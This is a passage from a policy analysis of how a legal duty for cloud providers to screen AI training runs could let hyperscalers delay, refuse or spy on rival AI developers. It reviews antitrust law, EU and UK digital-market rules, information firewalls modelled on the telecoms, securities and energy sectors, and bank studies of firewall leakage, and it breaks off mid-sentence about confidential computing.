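Hyperscalers have also had little opportunity to use screening as an excuse to delay or refuse a rival, since they have had no duty to screen American developers. A developer that suspected its supplier of doing this might keep quiet. If it is tied to a hyperscaler for seven or ten years and depends on it for its next cluster, it has good reason to settle a dispute privately.

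### How banks have over-complied

Banks have had screening duties for decades, and their record suggests that a provider can refuse too many customers even when it has no interest in harming them. For a 2018 study of "derisking", the practice of avoiding whole groups of customers instead of managing the risk each one poses, the US Government Accountability Office surveyed banks along the border with Mexico. An estimated 80% had closed accounts between 2014 and 2016 for reasons related to money-laundering risk. An estimated 80% had also limited or refused accounts for customers they considered high-risk because those customers attracted heavier regulatory oversight (both estimates have a margin of error of 11 percentage points).

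The account closures alone don't show over-compliance, since banks are supposed to close accounts that criminals use. The second figure is more worrying for AI developers, because those banks were avoiding customers over the trouble of serving them, regardless of what the individual customer had done.

A cloud company could make the same calculation. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a small developer pays $20 million a year and the provider keeps $8 million of it as profit before screening costs. Reviewing the developer's workloads costs $1 million. The provider estimates a 1% chance of missing a violation that would cost it $1 billion in penalties and lost business, which is an expected cost of $10 million. It therefore loses $3 million a year on average by serving this customer and would do better to drop it. If Amazon faced the same risk with Anthropic, whose contract may earn it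 more than $4 billion a year, the cost would be very small compared with that revenue.

Over-compliance would therefore fall mostly on small developers, which also have the fewest alternatives. The provider would be unlikely to drop its own lab on the same grounds, because it would lose all of the lab's future profits, not just a year's rent. The result could look much like a campaign against new competitors, even if nobody at the company had planned one.

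A regulator could look at which customers a provider drops to try to tell whether it fears penalties or wants to hold back rivals. A provider that fears penalties should also turn away small customers with expensive compliance needs that don't compete with it, such as university groups or drug companies training large models. If it drops only the developers whose products compete with its own, fear of penalties is a poor explanation. Few customers rent clusters large enough to need screening, though, so the regulator might have only three or four refusals to compare.

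## What does competition law already forbid?

No American, European or British competition rule mentions the screening of AI workloads. A developer that suspected its cloud company of stalling a training run would have to rely on general law about powerful suppliers. American law would rarely help. European law forbids more, and may soon stop some hyperscalers from using what they learn about customers to compete with them. But it gives a rival no clear right to equal service.

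### When American law forbids refusing a rival

Companies in the United States may generally choose their customers. The main exception is section 2 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits monopolisation. A plaintiff must prove that a company has monopoly power in some market and that it gained or kept that power by excluding competitors, not simply by having a better product. Courts seldom accept a refusal to supply a competitor as proof of such exclusion.

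The Supreme Court did accept it in *Aspen Skiing* (1985). One company owned three of the four ski areas in Aspen, Colorado, and a smaller company, Highlands, owned the fourth. For years they had sold a joint ticket to all four. Then the larger company offered Highlands such a low fixed share of the revenue that the arrangement collapsed, and it refused to sell Highlands lift tickets even at full retail price. Highlands' market share fell from about 20% to 11%. The Court upheld damages of $7.5 million because the larger company had given up sales and annoyed its own customers without a convincing business reason other than hurting its rival.

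*Trinko* (2004) made such claims much harder to win. A 1996 law required local telephone companies to let competitors use their networks, and a customer of one competitor sued Verizon for filling the competitors' orders late or badly. The Court rejected the claim. Verizon had never chosen to sell this kind of access, so it hadn't abandoned a profitable business, and telecoms regulators were already policing the problem. The Court also placed *Aspen Skiing* "at or near the outer boundary" of section 2.

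If a hyperscaler cut off Anthropic outright, the facts would look more like *Aspen Skiing*, since cloud companies rent out machines by choice and have rented them to Anthropic for years. Delivering new chips late or dragging out a review would look more like what Verizon allegedly did. So delays, which are harder to detect than a cutoff, are probably also harder to challenge in court.

Since *Trinko*, courts have also looked for evidence that the supplier sacrificed profit. In *Novell v. Microsoft* (2013), a federal appeals court rejected a claim that Microsoft had illegally withdrawn technical information from Novell, a competing software maker, partly because Novell couldn't show that Microsoft had given up short-term profits by doing so. When computing power is scarce, a provider that can quickly rent the machines a rival uses to another customer sacrifices little by refusing to serve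 the rival. A shortage therefore makes refusal easier to defend as well as more profitable.

### Suppliers below monopoly share

Most claims would fail before a court reached any of this, because no hyperscaler has a monopoly on cloud computing. In a 1945 case against the aluminium producer Alcoa, Judge Learned Hand wrote that 90% of a market was enough for a monopoly, 60% was doubtful and 33% was certainly too little. Later courts have usually required at least half. Synergy Research Group estimates that Amazon had about 29% of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025, Microsoft 20% and Google 13%.

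A developer could argue for a narrower market, such as clusters of 50,000 accelerators available within the next six months. One provider's share of that market might be far higher, but nobody publishes the figures. A developer that had built its software around Google's own chips could also argue that Google has a monopoly over customers like itself. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in a 1992 case against Kodak, which had restricted spare parts for photocopiers that customers already owned. Lower courts have mostly confined that case to suppliers that changed their policy after the sale. Anthropic would have trouble relying on it, because its prospectus shows that it knew the risks of depending on these suppliers.

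Section 2 also prohibits attempts to monopolise, which require less market power than monopolisation itself. But the plaintiff must show that the attempt had a dangerous probability of success, which here would mean monopolising the market for AI models. If several comparable frontier models soon coexist, as Jassy expects, delaying one of them is unlikely to give anyone a monopoly.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act is more promising when the cloud company owns only part of an AI lab. It prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, even if no one has a monopoly. Coordination between Google and its own AI lab wouldn't count as an agreement, because the law treats a company and its wholly owned subsidiary as one. But Microsoft owns only part of OpenAI, so if the two agreed to delay Anthropic's workloads, a court would probably treat this as an agreement between separate companies. A partly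 owned lab may therefore expose the cloud company to more legal risk than an in-house lab, even though the in-house lab gives it a more direct motive.

The FTC, whose staff study examined these incentives, could also bring a case. It opened a broad antitrust investigation of Microsoft in late 2024, covering cloud services, software licensing and AI. In February 2026, Bloomberg reported that the agency had sent formal demands for information to several of Microsoft's competitors. The FTC doesn't appear to have brought charges. Much of the reported inquiry concerns whether Microsoft makes its software more expensive or harder to use on other clouds. Findings on that question would give a court little evidence of how Microsoft treats an AI developer on its own cloud.

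### European law on dominant suppliers

Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids companies to abuse a dominant position. A company can be dominant with a smaller market share than US law requires for a monopoly. The EU's courts presume dominance at 50%, while the European Commission, which enforces the rule, considers it unlikely below 40%.

The law on refusing to deal with a competitor starts from *Bronner* (1998), in which an Austrian newspaper wanted to use a larger newspaper's home-delivery network. The EU's Court of Justice held that a dominant company had to share such a network only if refusal would eliminate all competition from the applicant, the refusal had no objective justification, and the network was indispensable to the applicant's business. A developer with three other clouds available would not meet the last condition.

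In February 2025 the Court limited this test. Google had refused to make an electric-car-charging app work with Android Auto, its software for cars, and the Italian competition authority had fined it about €100 million. The Court ruled that access didn't have to be indispensable, because Google had designed Android Auto for other companies' apps and not just for its own. Hyperscalers also build their clouds for outside customers, so a developer could make the same argument, but it would still have to show that the cloud company was dominant.

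### The Digital Markets Act

Under the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), the Commission names large platforms as "gatekeepers" for specific services. A fixed list of duties then applies, with no need to prove dominance or harm in the particular case.

The duty in Article 6(2) fits the screening problem best. It forbids a gatekeeper to compete with its business users by using non-public data that they generate or provide when they use the service. Such data includes what the gatekeeper can infer from their commercial activities or collect through them. This would probably cover the power readings, traffic records and chip-hours that AWS's standard promise about customer content seems to leave out, though no court has ruled on this.

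The rule restricts how a gatekeeper uses data, so a cloud company could still collect all the evidence that a screening law required, but it couldn't pass on a rival's training schedule to help its own lab choose a launch date. Proving a breach would be difficult because a lab can give many reasons for bringing its launch forward by a month, and only internal messages or access records might show that it knew about the rival's schedule.

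Microsoft's Azure and AWS are not yet subject to this rule. The Commission began investigating both in November 2025 and set out its preliminary view in June 2026 (European Commission, *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services*, 2026). Neither cloud meets the DMA's numerical tests, such as the number of users, but the Commission can also designate a service on other evidence. The Commission pointed to the companies' investments, to customers who find it costly to leave, and to the companies' AI tools and partnerships, which it said had become decisive when businesses choose a cloud. It also found that AWS and Azure seemed to keep a large part of the growing demand that AI creates.

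Stan (2026), in *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November*, cites an October Bloomberg report that the Commission had drafted a decision and planned to adopt it in November, though the date could slip. The Commission had still not adopted it by 6 December, when Pritchard (2026), in *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA*, relayed a Reuters report in which two unnamed sources said the EU would name both clouds as gatekeepers. Once named, the companies will have six months to comply, so the duties could apply from about the middle of 2027. Stan gives the maximum fine as 10% of worldwide sales, or 20% for repeated breaches. AWS objects that the EU's Data Act already regulates cloud services and that more rules could discourage investment.

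The investigation leaves out Google's cloud, and Microsoft has complained about the omission, according to InternetUA's *ЄС запровадить жорсткі правила для хмарних сервісів Microsoft та Amazon* (2026), which relays Bloomberg. The objection is a good one for screening, since Google both supplies Anthropic and competes with it directly, though Microsoft obviously has an interest in seeing a competitor regulated. The Commission has named Google a gatekeeper for services such as search, but those decisions don't restrict what Google does with data from its cloud customers.

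The DMA is also weaker on equal treatment than news coverage suggests. Foo, reporting for Reuters in June, listed limits on self-preferencing among the duties that designation would bring, but in the law that limit concerns how a gatekeeper ranks its own products against others', for example in search results. A separate duty to offer fair and non-discriminatory access covers app stores, search engines and social networks, but not clouds. A hyperscaler that delivered new chips to its own lab first, or reviewed a rival's workloads more slowly, might break neither rule. The Commission seems aware that the duties may not suit the cloud, since it opened a third investigation into whether they can deal with unfair practices there.

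Gatekeepers must also give business users free and continuous access to the data that their use of the service generates. This might help a developer that suspects throttling to gather evidence, since it could ask for its cluster's network and power records and compare them with its own logs.

These protections apply to services offered to business users established in the EU, or to end users there. The French developer Mistral would qualify if it trained its models on Azure. An American developer training a model in Indiana might not, even if it later sold the model in Europe.

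### The British position

In July 2025 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) finished an investigation of cloud services. It found that AWS and Microsoft each received 30% to 40% of customer spending on cloud infrastructure in Britain, and that Google was third with 5% to 10%. Fewer than 1% of customers switched provider each year. The CMA blamed this partly on fees for moving data out and on technical differences between clouds. It also found that Microsoft's software licences put AWS and Google at a disadvantage.

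The inquiry group recommended that the CMA consider giving both companies "strategic market status". This status, Britain's closest equivalent to being a gatekeeper under the DMA, is for companies with substantial and entrenched power in a digital activity. The CMA writes specific conduct rules for each company it designates, and the law lets it prohibit discriminatory terms and unfair uses of data. It could therefore write a rule about screening, such as a maximum time for reviewing a competitor's workload, which the DMA's fixed list of rules doesn't allow for.

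In March 2026 the CMA announced a strategic market status investigation of Microsoft's business software, to begin in May. For cloud services, it relied for the time being on promises from AWS and Microsoft about data-transfer fees and interoperability, and it does not appear to have designated either company's cloud business.

The CMA had earlier reviewed the hyperscalers' investments in AI developers under its merger rules. It concluded in 2024 and 2025 that Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic and Microsoft's with OpenAI didn't meet the legal tests for a merger, so it couldn't open full reviews. British merger law therefore did not remove the ownership ties that create the conflict.

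### A legal duty as an excuse

In an ordinary refusal case, the supplier has to give a business reason, and the plaintiff tries to show that it's false. A screening duty would provide that reason in advance, because the provider could say that it suspended a workload when the law required it to resolve its doubts first. A judge who knows little about training runs would hesitate to call those doubts unreasonable.

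American courts dealt with a similar defence when AT&T ran most of the country's telephone network. AT&T restricted other companies' equipment, saying it had to protect the network, but competitors suspected it was protecting its own equipment sales. In *Phonetele v. AT&T* (1981), a federal appeals court held that AT&T could escape liability if it had a reasonable basis for thinking its actions necessary. That basis had to be concrete facts that the regulator recognised as legitimate, not a general appeal to the public interest.

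Under that test, a cloud provider would need to cite a specific finding, such as a power reading that contradicted the developer's declaration, and a rule that made the discrepancy matter. The dated review records described earlier would be the main evidence. But a provider that saw a real discrepancy would probably win even if it was glad of the chance to delay a competitor. A hostile provider would rarely have to invent a discrepancy, because screening classifiers regularly produce false alarms.

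European courts have been tougher on companies that take it upon themselves to block rivals' products on safety grounds. Hilti, which makes nail guns, tried to keep other companies' nails out of its tools and argued that those nails were dangerous. The EU's General Court rejected this defence in 1991. Britain, where the dispute arose, had product safety laws and authorities to enforce them, and the court held that it was not a dominant company's job to act on its own initiative to remove products it considered dangerous. A cloud company that blocked a rival's model today because it thought the model unsafe would face the same objection. A screening law would weaken the objection by making safety checks part of the cloud company's job.

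In Europe, however, a company is still responsible for anticompetitive conduct if regulation left it free to act otherwise. Deutsche Telekom charged competitors so much for access to its telephone lines that they couldn't match its retail prices. The German regulator had approved those charges, but in 2010 the Court of Justice upheld a fine of €12.6 million because Deutsche Telekom could have adjusted its retail prices. By the same logic, if a screening law allowed a provider either to slow a workload or to ask for more documents while the workload kept running, the provider would be responsible for choosing to slow it.

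### When regulation displaces antitrust

An American provider might have the even stronger defence that the screening law had removed the antitrust claim altogether. In *Credit Suisse v. Billing* (2007), investors sued ten investment banks that had managed share offerings during the dot-com boom. They claimed the banks had jointly forced buyers to pay inflated commissions, or to promise to buy more shares later at higher prices. The Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding whether the banks had done this. It held that securities law had implicitly displaced antitrust law in this area, even though the securities regulator disapproved of the alleged practices.

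The Court looked at four conditions. The table applies them to the export rule of November 2026 and to a hypothetical law that required cloud companies to screen all large customers under an active regulator.

| Condition | *Credit Suisse* | Export rule of November 2026 | Hypothetical screening law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A regulator has authority over the conduct | Yes, over how banks sell new shares | Partly: it decides on licences, but can't make a provider apply | Yes, if it can review delays and refusals |
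| The regulator uses that authority | Yes | Too early to tell | Probably |
| Antitrust law could give conflicting instructions | Yes, because legal and illegal sales practices looked much alike | Some risk | High risk: one law penalises haste, the other delay |
| The conduct is central to what the regulator oversees | Yes | Yes for serving foreign customers, no for American rivals | Yes |

A provider's use of this defence might work today against a Chinese developer, but probably would not against an American one, since no screening duty covers American developers. Under the hypothetical law, the defence would have a good chance of success. More active supervision would strengthen it, so a government that set up a capable screening regulator might unintentionally take away developers' right to sue. That would matter less if the regulator itself punished unfair delays.

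Regulation doesn't automatically displace competition law. In 1973 the Supreme Court ruled against Otter Tail, an electricity company that had refused to supply towns wanting to replace it with their own local utilities. A federal regulator had some power over electricity supply, but the refusal was Otter Tail's own decision, and the Court wouldn't assume that Congress had meant to exempt it.

Congress can settle the question with a savings clause, which states that a new law leaves older ones intact, but the wording matters. The securities laws preserved other legal rights only in general terms, and the investors in *Credit Suisse* lost. The telephone law in *Trinko* specifically preserved the antitrust laws, and the Court agreed that Verizon had no immunity. Verizon won anyway, because the clause preserved only claims that antitrust law already allowed, and a claim about slow service to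 competitors wasn't among them.

A screening law meant to protect developers would therefore need two provisions. One would explicitly preserve antitrust claims. The other would forbid any provider, whatever its market share, to use screening to disadvantage a competitor, and would let the developer sue or complain to the regulator. Lawmakers would also have to be careful with any immunity for providers, because immunity like that for banks' reports, without an exception for bad faith, could cancel both provisions.

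### Sharing information about customers

Egan and Heim propose that cloud companies pool customer data to catch training runs split across providers, which would also require the companies to cooperate with each other.

Section 1 doesn't ban all exchanges of information between competitors. Courts consider what the companies share, how recent and specific it is, and whether it could help them fix prices or limit supply. Sharing current figures for named customers is riskiest. If Amazon, Google and Microsoft all knew how much capacity Anthropic had elsewhere and when its other contracts ended, each could judge how badly Anthropic needed its next cluster and charge accordingly, even if the three never discussed prices.

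Congress has allowed such exchanges before. A 2001 law lets banks warn each other about customers they suspect of money laundering and protects them from liability for doing so. A 2015 law exempted companies from antitrust claims when they shared information about cyberattacks. Both laws cover information about suspected wrongdoing, whereas pooling data on every large customer's compute use would go well beyond that, since nearly all of those customers would have done nothing wrong. The problem would mostly disappear if each provider reported only to the regulator.

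### The 2026 request for an exemption

In September 2026 Amodei called for antitrust permission that would let competing AI developers agree to slow development because of safety concerns. AI companies took the idea to Congress and federal regulators and asked for a broad exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

The case for an exemption is that a developer that slows down alone loses customers to those that don't. If every developer would prefer a slower pace but none is willing to go first, they need an agreement, and an agreement among competitors to limit what they produce is a classic violation of section 1. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' association's ban on competitive bidding, which the association had defended by saying that cheap bids led to unsafe buildings. The Court held that competitors couldn't defend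 such an agreement by arguing that competition itself was dangerous. Developers that agreed to postpone their next models would be making much the same argument.

The Trump administration responded coldly. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulations (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was giving a personal opinion, did not name Anthropic, and noted that the president would set AI policy. According to a Law360 headline, the administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out. No exemption appears to have followed.

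Within a week of Ferguson's remarks, a private lawsuit claimed that four developers had already worked together to slow AI development, potentially harming paying subscribers (AP, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*, 2026). These are allegations, and publicly calling for permission to coordinate is not the same as coordinating. Companies can also lobby the government together without breaking antitrust law.

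Others doubt that developers need an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose a structure for safety talks instead. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that companies already have several ways to work together on safety, with varying degrees of legal protection and government oversight. For example, they can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue. The president can also sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors under the Defense Production Act, which gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. Both routes require the government's cooperation. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether existing law could handle an agreed slowdown, and they were still debating whether companies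 needed clearer official guidance.

A slowdown agreement would be much more effective if the cloud companies enforced it. Cartels often collapse because members secretly break the agreement or a newcomer ignores it. Providers that screened training runs could detect secret breaches and refuse computing power to such newcomers. Google and SpaceX develop AI and also supply computing power. If they helped set a limit on the size of training runs and then applied it to a start-up that had never agreed to it, they would be deciding how fast a new competitor could grow.

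An exemption could guard against this by covering only agreements between developers about their own training. Any agreement about which customers a cloud will serve would remain under ordinary antitrust law. A government could also set the limit itself. Developers would then need neither an agreement nor an exemption, but the cloud companies might still check who obeyed.

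## Can a firewall keep what screeners see away from the company's own AI lab?

The EU's Digital Markets Act may soon forbid AWS and Azure to use customers' data to compete with them, but a breach is hard to prove once the provider's AI lab has the data. An information firewall is meant to keep the data from reaching the lab at all. It combines rules, staffing and technical barriers so that what one part of a company learns stays there. American telephone, securities and electricity companies have had to control information in this way for decades. Studies of banks have found some firewalls that leaked and others that seem to have held. Even a perfect firewall would not stop a provider from delaying or refusing a rival.

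### The parts of a working firewall

Suppose a law made Google verify Anthropic's training runs. Google would put the work in a separate compliance unit with its own staff, offices and computer systems. The unit would receive Anthropic's declarations, bills, power readings and traffic records, and would report only whether the workload complies, needs an explanation, or goes to the regulator. Engineers who run the data centres would still see some of the same data, because they need it to fix faults. So the firewall would have to separate the whole cloud business from the Gemini team, with a tighter barrier around the compliance unit.

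The firewall should still let information pass from Google's own lab to the screening unit. The unit would screen that lab too, so the lab would have to submit the same declarations as Anthropic, but it would learn nothing about Anthropic.

The system would record everyone who opened a rival's file, when they opened it, and what they looked at. A case against Virtu Americas, which traded for itself and also carried out orders for large investors, shows why this matters. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) alleged that from January 2018 to April 2019, the firm failed to keep its own traders out of a database of customers' names, trades and prices (*Virtu Financial, Inc.; Virtu Americas LLC*, 2025). Employees could get in with two generic usernames and passwords that many of them knew, according to the complaint as described in Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments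 for Q4 2025*. Investment Executive reported that the SEC also alleged the firm hadn't tracked who looked at the data and so couldn't determine whether its traders had used it. Virtu Americas accepted a $2.5 million penalty without admitting or denying the allegations.

Logs don't stop a compliance officer from remembering what she read when she moves to the Gemini team. A firewall therefore needs a waiting period before such moves, long enough for the information to go out of date. If a training run takes three months and the release follows some months later, six months is probably the minimum. Someone who has seen a rival's plans for its next data centre would need to wait much longer.

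Pay is harder to separate. Google could base the unit's bonuses on prompt and accurate reviews, but if it also paid the staff in Alphabet shares, they would gain when Gemini did well. Paying them in cash would remove that incentive, though their promotions would still depend on the same company. Wall Street set a precedent in 2003, when ten investment firms agreed to a settlement of about $1.4 billion over biased share research and had to stop their investment bankers from influencing research analysts' pay.

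A ban on using the information for anything except screening would cover whatever got past these barriers. An outside auditor would check both the barriers and the ban by reading the logs, following up on staff who had changed jobs, and comparing the lab's decisions with what the compliance unit knew at the time. The auditor could also plant false information, such as a completion date in an invented customer's file, and see whether it appeared in the lab's planning documents.

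Sometimes a person outside the unit has a good reason to see a file. Sacks and Blau (2023), in *Investment Banking Compliance*, count "wall-crossing" procedures among the minimum elements of a securities firm's barrier. These procedures let a named person receive confidential information for a stated reason but bar that person from trading on it. Under a similar rule for AI, if Google's chief executive read Anthropic's file to decide whether to report it to the government, he would have to stay out of decisions about Gemini's launch date until Anthropic's model was released. Few companies would accept that, so it would be better to let the head of compliance decide alone.

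### Three laws a firewall could copy

Section 222(b) of the Communications Act, in the U.S. Code (2021), applies when a telephone carrier obtains confidential information from another carrier to provide a service. The receiving carrier "shall use such information only for such purpose" and may not use it for "its own marketing efforts".

Verizon broke this rule in a way a cloud company easily could. When a Verizon customer switched to a cable company's phone service, the new carrier had to ask Verizon to transfer the number. Verizon used those requests to identify customers who were leaving and offered them discounts and gift cards to stay. The telecoms regulator ordered it to stop in 2008, and a federal appeals court upheld the order the next year. Verizon had a legitimate need for the information, just as a screening provider would.

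The same section protects records of how customers use the network, including the "quantity, technical configuration, type, destination, location, and amount of use". A similar list for the cloud would cover chip-hours, cluster layouts and traffic records, which AWS's standard promise about customer content seems to leave out. But section 222(b) doesn't require carriers to build any barriers, and enforcement depends on a regulator finding out that a carrier misused the information.

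Section 15(g) of the Securities Exchange Act deals with that problem by requiring brokers and dealers to "establish, maintain, and enforce written policies and procedures reasonably designed" to prevent misuse of important non-public information (U.S. Code, 2017). The SEC can therefore act against a firm for having a weak barrier, without showing that anyone traded on what got through. A similar rule would be valuable for AI, since a regulator could check a provider's passwords and logs much more easily than it could prove why a lab had moved a launch date. The rule's weakness is that the word "reasonably" lets each firm design its own barrier and leaves the regulator to argue later about whether it was adequate.

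US energy regulation is the most detailed of the three, and its problem is the most similar to the cloud's. An electricity company may own transmission lines that rival power sellers depend on while also selling power itself. FERC's *The Standards of Conduct for Transmission Providers Include Three Primary Rules*, a summary from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, lists independent functioning, no conduit and transparency. The operative text is in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Standards of Conduct* (2022):

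- **Independent functioning:** staff who run the transmission lines "must function independently of" those who sell power. Neither group may do the other's work.
- **No conduit:** the company is "prohibited from using anyone as a conduit" to pass non-public transmission information to its sales staff. This also stops a lawyer or consultant from carrying it across.
- **Transparency:** the company must publish its procedures, the facilities that the two groups share, and the name of anyone who moves between them. Notice of a transfer stays online for 90 days.

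The transparency rule also covers leaks. If the company's sales staff receive non-public information about the transmission system, the company must publish it immediately. If the information concerns a particular customer, the company publishes only a notice that the leak happened. A cloud firewall would mostly need the notice-only rule, because publishing Anthropic's leaked training schedule, for example, would give it to every other competitor.

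The energy rules also address some excuses a cloud company might make for sharing information. Staff on both sides may talk when necessary to keep the system running, but the energy company must record what they exchanged and keep the record for five years. A customer may agree in writing to let the sales staff see its information, but the company must publish that consent and state that it gave no preferential treatment in return. Without a rule like the second, a cloud company could offer a rival earlier access to new chips in exchange for a look at the rival's plans.

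Two of the definitions would need changing. The rules presume that a company controls another if it holds at least 10% of the votes. Google's and Amazon's shares in Anthropic carry no votes, so the presumption wouldn't cover them. A regulator would want to count economic stakes too, because a provider might pass a rival's information to a lab it only partly owns. The rules also separate only employees who work on transmission or sales "on a day-to-day basis", so a chief executive who oversees both businesses may belong to neither group. The no-conduit rule forbids him to pass information to the sales staff, but he can still know it when making his own decisions.

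| Model | What the company must do | What a regulator has to show | Main gap for AI screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone, § 222(b) | Use a rival's information only for the service | Misuse | Requires no barriers |
| Securities, § 15(g) | Keep and enforce reasonable procedures | A weak barrier | Leaves the design to the firm |
| Energy, Standards of Conduct | Separate staff, block leaks, publish transfers and lapses | A forbidden contact, leak or omission | Executives above both groups |

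A screening law could combine these rules by banning other uses of the information as section 222(b) does, making weak barriers an offence as section 15(g) does, and adopting the energy regulator's staffing and publication rules.

### Amazon and its sellers' data

Amazon has already had to accept restrictions of this kind in another business. It runs an online marketplace for independent sellers and competes with them as a retailer, so it can see which of its competitors' products sell well. In 2020 the European Commission reached the preliminary view that Amazon was dominant in marketplace services in France and Germany and distorted competition by using sellers' non-public data "to calibrate its retail decisions" (European Commission, *Commission accepts commitments by Amazon barring it from using marketplace seller data*, 2022).

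Amazon had an internal policy against using individual sellers' data to develop its own products, but in April 2020 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that some employees had got around it. In one reported case, they looked at supposedly aggregate sales figures for a car-boot organiser when nearly all the sales came from one small company. Amazon said such conduct would violate its policies and opened an investigation.

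Aggregate figures would protect AI developers just as badly. A report on "total demand from customers with more than 50,000 accelerators" might cover only two companies, and Google's lab could probably guess which ones.

Amazon disputed the Commission's findings but offered commitments, including a promise not to use non-public seller data for retail operations that compete with the sellers. The European Commission's *Case AT.40462* (2022) made the commitments legally binding that December. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, compared the data promise to "creating a data silo". In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Vestager on the decision to make binding commitments*, she stressed that it covered both employees and the algorithms that largely drove Amazon's business decisions.

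Hyperscalers use software to forecast demand and decide where to install chips. If a forecasting program were trained on every customer's usage and also used to guide the in-house lab, it could reveal a rival's plans to the lab even if no employee saw the rival's data.

In its *Decision to accept binding commitments under the Competition Act 1998 from Amazon* (2023), Britain's CMA accepted a similar promise and listed the decisions that seller data must not inform, including which products Amazon adds, which suppliers it approaches, how much stock it plans to hold and what prices it sets. Before this, sellers had to let Amazon use their data in connection with any of its products or services. A list is easier to audit than a general ban because the auditor knows which decisions to examine. For an AI lab, the list might cover launch dates, prices, the size and timing of training runs, and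 bids for new chips.

According to EUbusiness, the European data commitments last five years, an independent trustee monitors them, and Amazon can be fined up to 10% of its turnover for a breach. After sellers and others commented on the first draft, Amazon agreed to stronger powers for the trustee and a central way to complain, according to SCL's *European Commission accepts commitments by Amazon barring it from using marketplace seller* (2022). Neither authority ruled on whether Amazon had broken the law. The trustee's findings don't appear to be public, so outsiders can't easily judge how well the silo works.

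### Do firewalls leak?

The best evidence comes from banks, because they have to record their trades. A bank that lends to a company often learns about a takeover or a fall in profits before the public does. EU law lets the bank trade that company's shares for its own profit only if a firewall keeps such information from its traders.

In *Know Your Customer*, Haselmann, Leuz and Schreiber (2023) tested whether those firewalls work in Germany. They combined the central bank's loan register with every trade that German-licensed banks reported between 2012 and 2017, and studied about 168 million trades around 39,994 corporate events. For each event, they compared trades by the company's main lenders with trades by other banks. They also compared each lender's trades in its borrowers' shares with its trades in other companies in the same industry.

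A bank that traded at random would be on the right side of the market both before and after an event 25% of the time. Banks overall were on the right side 25.7% of the time. For unscheduled events that moved the share price by more than 2%, the probability was 6.2 percentage points higher when the bank was one of the company's main lenders. These events surprised the market, so they should have been difficult to predict without inside information.

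Two further tests make it unlikely that the lenders simply understood their borrowers better. First, banks had the advantage only while they were lending to the company, whereas expertise would have outlasted the loan. The second test covered events, such as joint ventures, that involved a borrower and a second company the bank didn't lend to. Banks were about 20 percentage points more likely to trade the second company's shares in the right direction around these events, but had no such advantage around that company's other events.

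The extra profit was about €400,000 per quarter for each lending relationship. Banks with such relationships had 11 of them on average, so the total was roughly €18 million a year per bank. The banks built their positions through many small trades, and the pattern disappeared for price changes above 10%, the ones regulators would be most likely to investigate. Both findings are consistent with banks hiding what they were doing, though the researchers couldn't observe any information changing hands.

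Moving the traders into a separate company didn't clearly help either. A 2013 German law required the largest trading banks to put this activity in a legally separate subsidiary by July 2016. Haselmann and colleagues found similar signs of informed trading before and after the deadline, though the law had many exceptions and the data end 18 months later.

One possible route for the leak is particularly relevant to cloud companies. Banking rules require a central risk department that can see both loans and trades, so it has information from both sides of the firewall. If it learns that a borrower is about to announce good news while the bank's traders are betting against the company, it may lower the traders' limit. The traders can infer something from the lower limit even if nobody explains it. The study found that banks were more likely to close such losing positions before the news, although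 direct leaks could also have caused this.

A hyperscaler's capacity planners divide machines between outside customers and the in-house lab, so they need to know what each wants. If Google's planners tell the Gemini team that its new cluster will be six weeks late because another customer has extended a reservation, the team may be able to work out that a rival's training run is behind schedule.

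Some evidence on firewalls is more encouraging. *China Walls* (Lee, Nathan and Wang, 2024) examined 20 million currency trades involving the Israeli shekel between January 2019 and March 2024. It looked at days when a bank's currency dealer made an exceptionally large trade, which suggests it had valuable information. If the information leaked, investment funds owned by the same bank should have traded more than unrelated funds.

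The researchers found no sign that funds with the same owner as the dealer traded more on those days. Outside funds that regularly did business with the dealer did trade more, so the method could detect information sharing. Funds that belonged to the same bank and had no wall between them reacted even more strongly to each other's large trades. This suggests that the walls had some effect, because companies with the same owner shared information freely without them. The test could still have missed a small leak. In the December 2024 version of the paper, the researchers could rule out only an increase of more than 0.53 standard deviations (a measure of how much trading normally varies), while the outside funds' trading rose by 0.76.

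Lee and colleagues suggest that their results may differ from the German ones because the German data came from a period when the United States was still introducing stricter rules. The SEC oversaw all the banks in their study, and it can fine a firm for an inadequate wall even if nobody misused the information. But the two studies tested different barriers and kinds of information, so the comparison doesn't prove that enforcement caused the difference in results.

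Other research, though, also suggests that information leaks from takeover advisers. Thomas Jefferson University's *Do Big Banks Skirt M&A Laws?* describes a study of 3,846 mergers, which found that mutual funds bought shares in about 22% of the takeover targets their own bank was advising, compared with 2% of other targets. Limbach (2022) found signs that more information leaked from some advisers than from others before takeovers. These signs weakened after the SEC took action against an adviser's senior staff.

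A regulator would find it much harder to test a cloud company's firewall in this way. Banks make millions of recorded trades, and share prices show which ones were well timed. An AI lab makes a few major launches a year, for reasons it doesn't publish. Suppose leaked information raised a lab's chance of timing a launch well from 26% to 32%, about the same increase as in the German study. A statistician would need roughly 400 launches, or a century of data at four launches a year, to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A regulator would therefore have to rely on inspecting the barrier itself, which makes the access logs and a rule like section 15(g) more important for AI than for banking.

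### Using hardware to show the screener less

A provider can't leak what it never sees, and confidential computing would use the chips themselves to hide a developer's code and data from it. Heim and colleagues think that with further research, developers could also use it to prove, for example, that they had run a particular safety evaluation. A check on the size of a training run might work like this:

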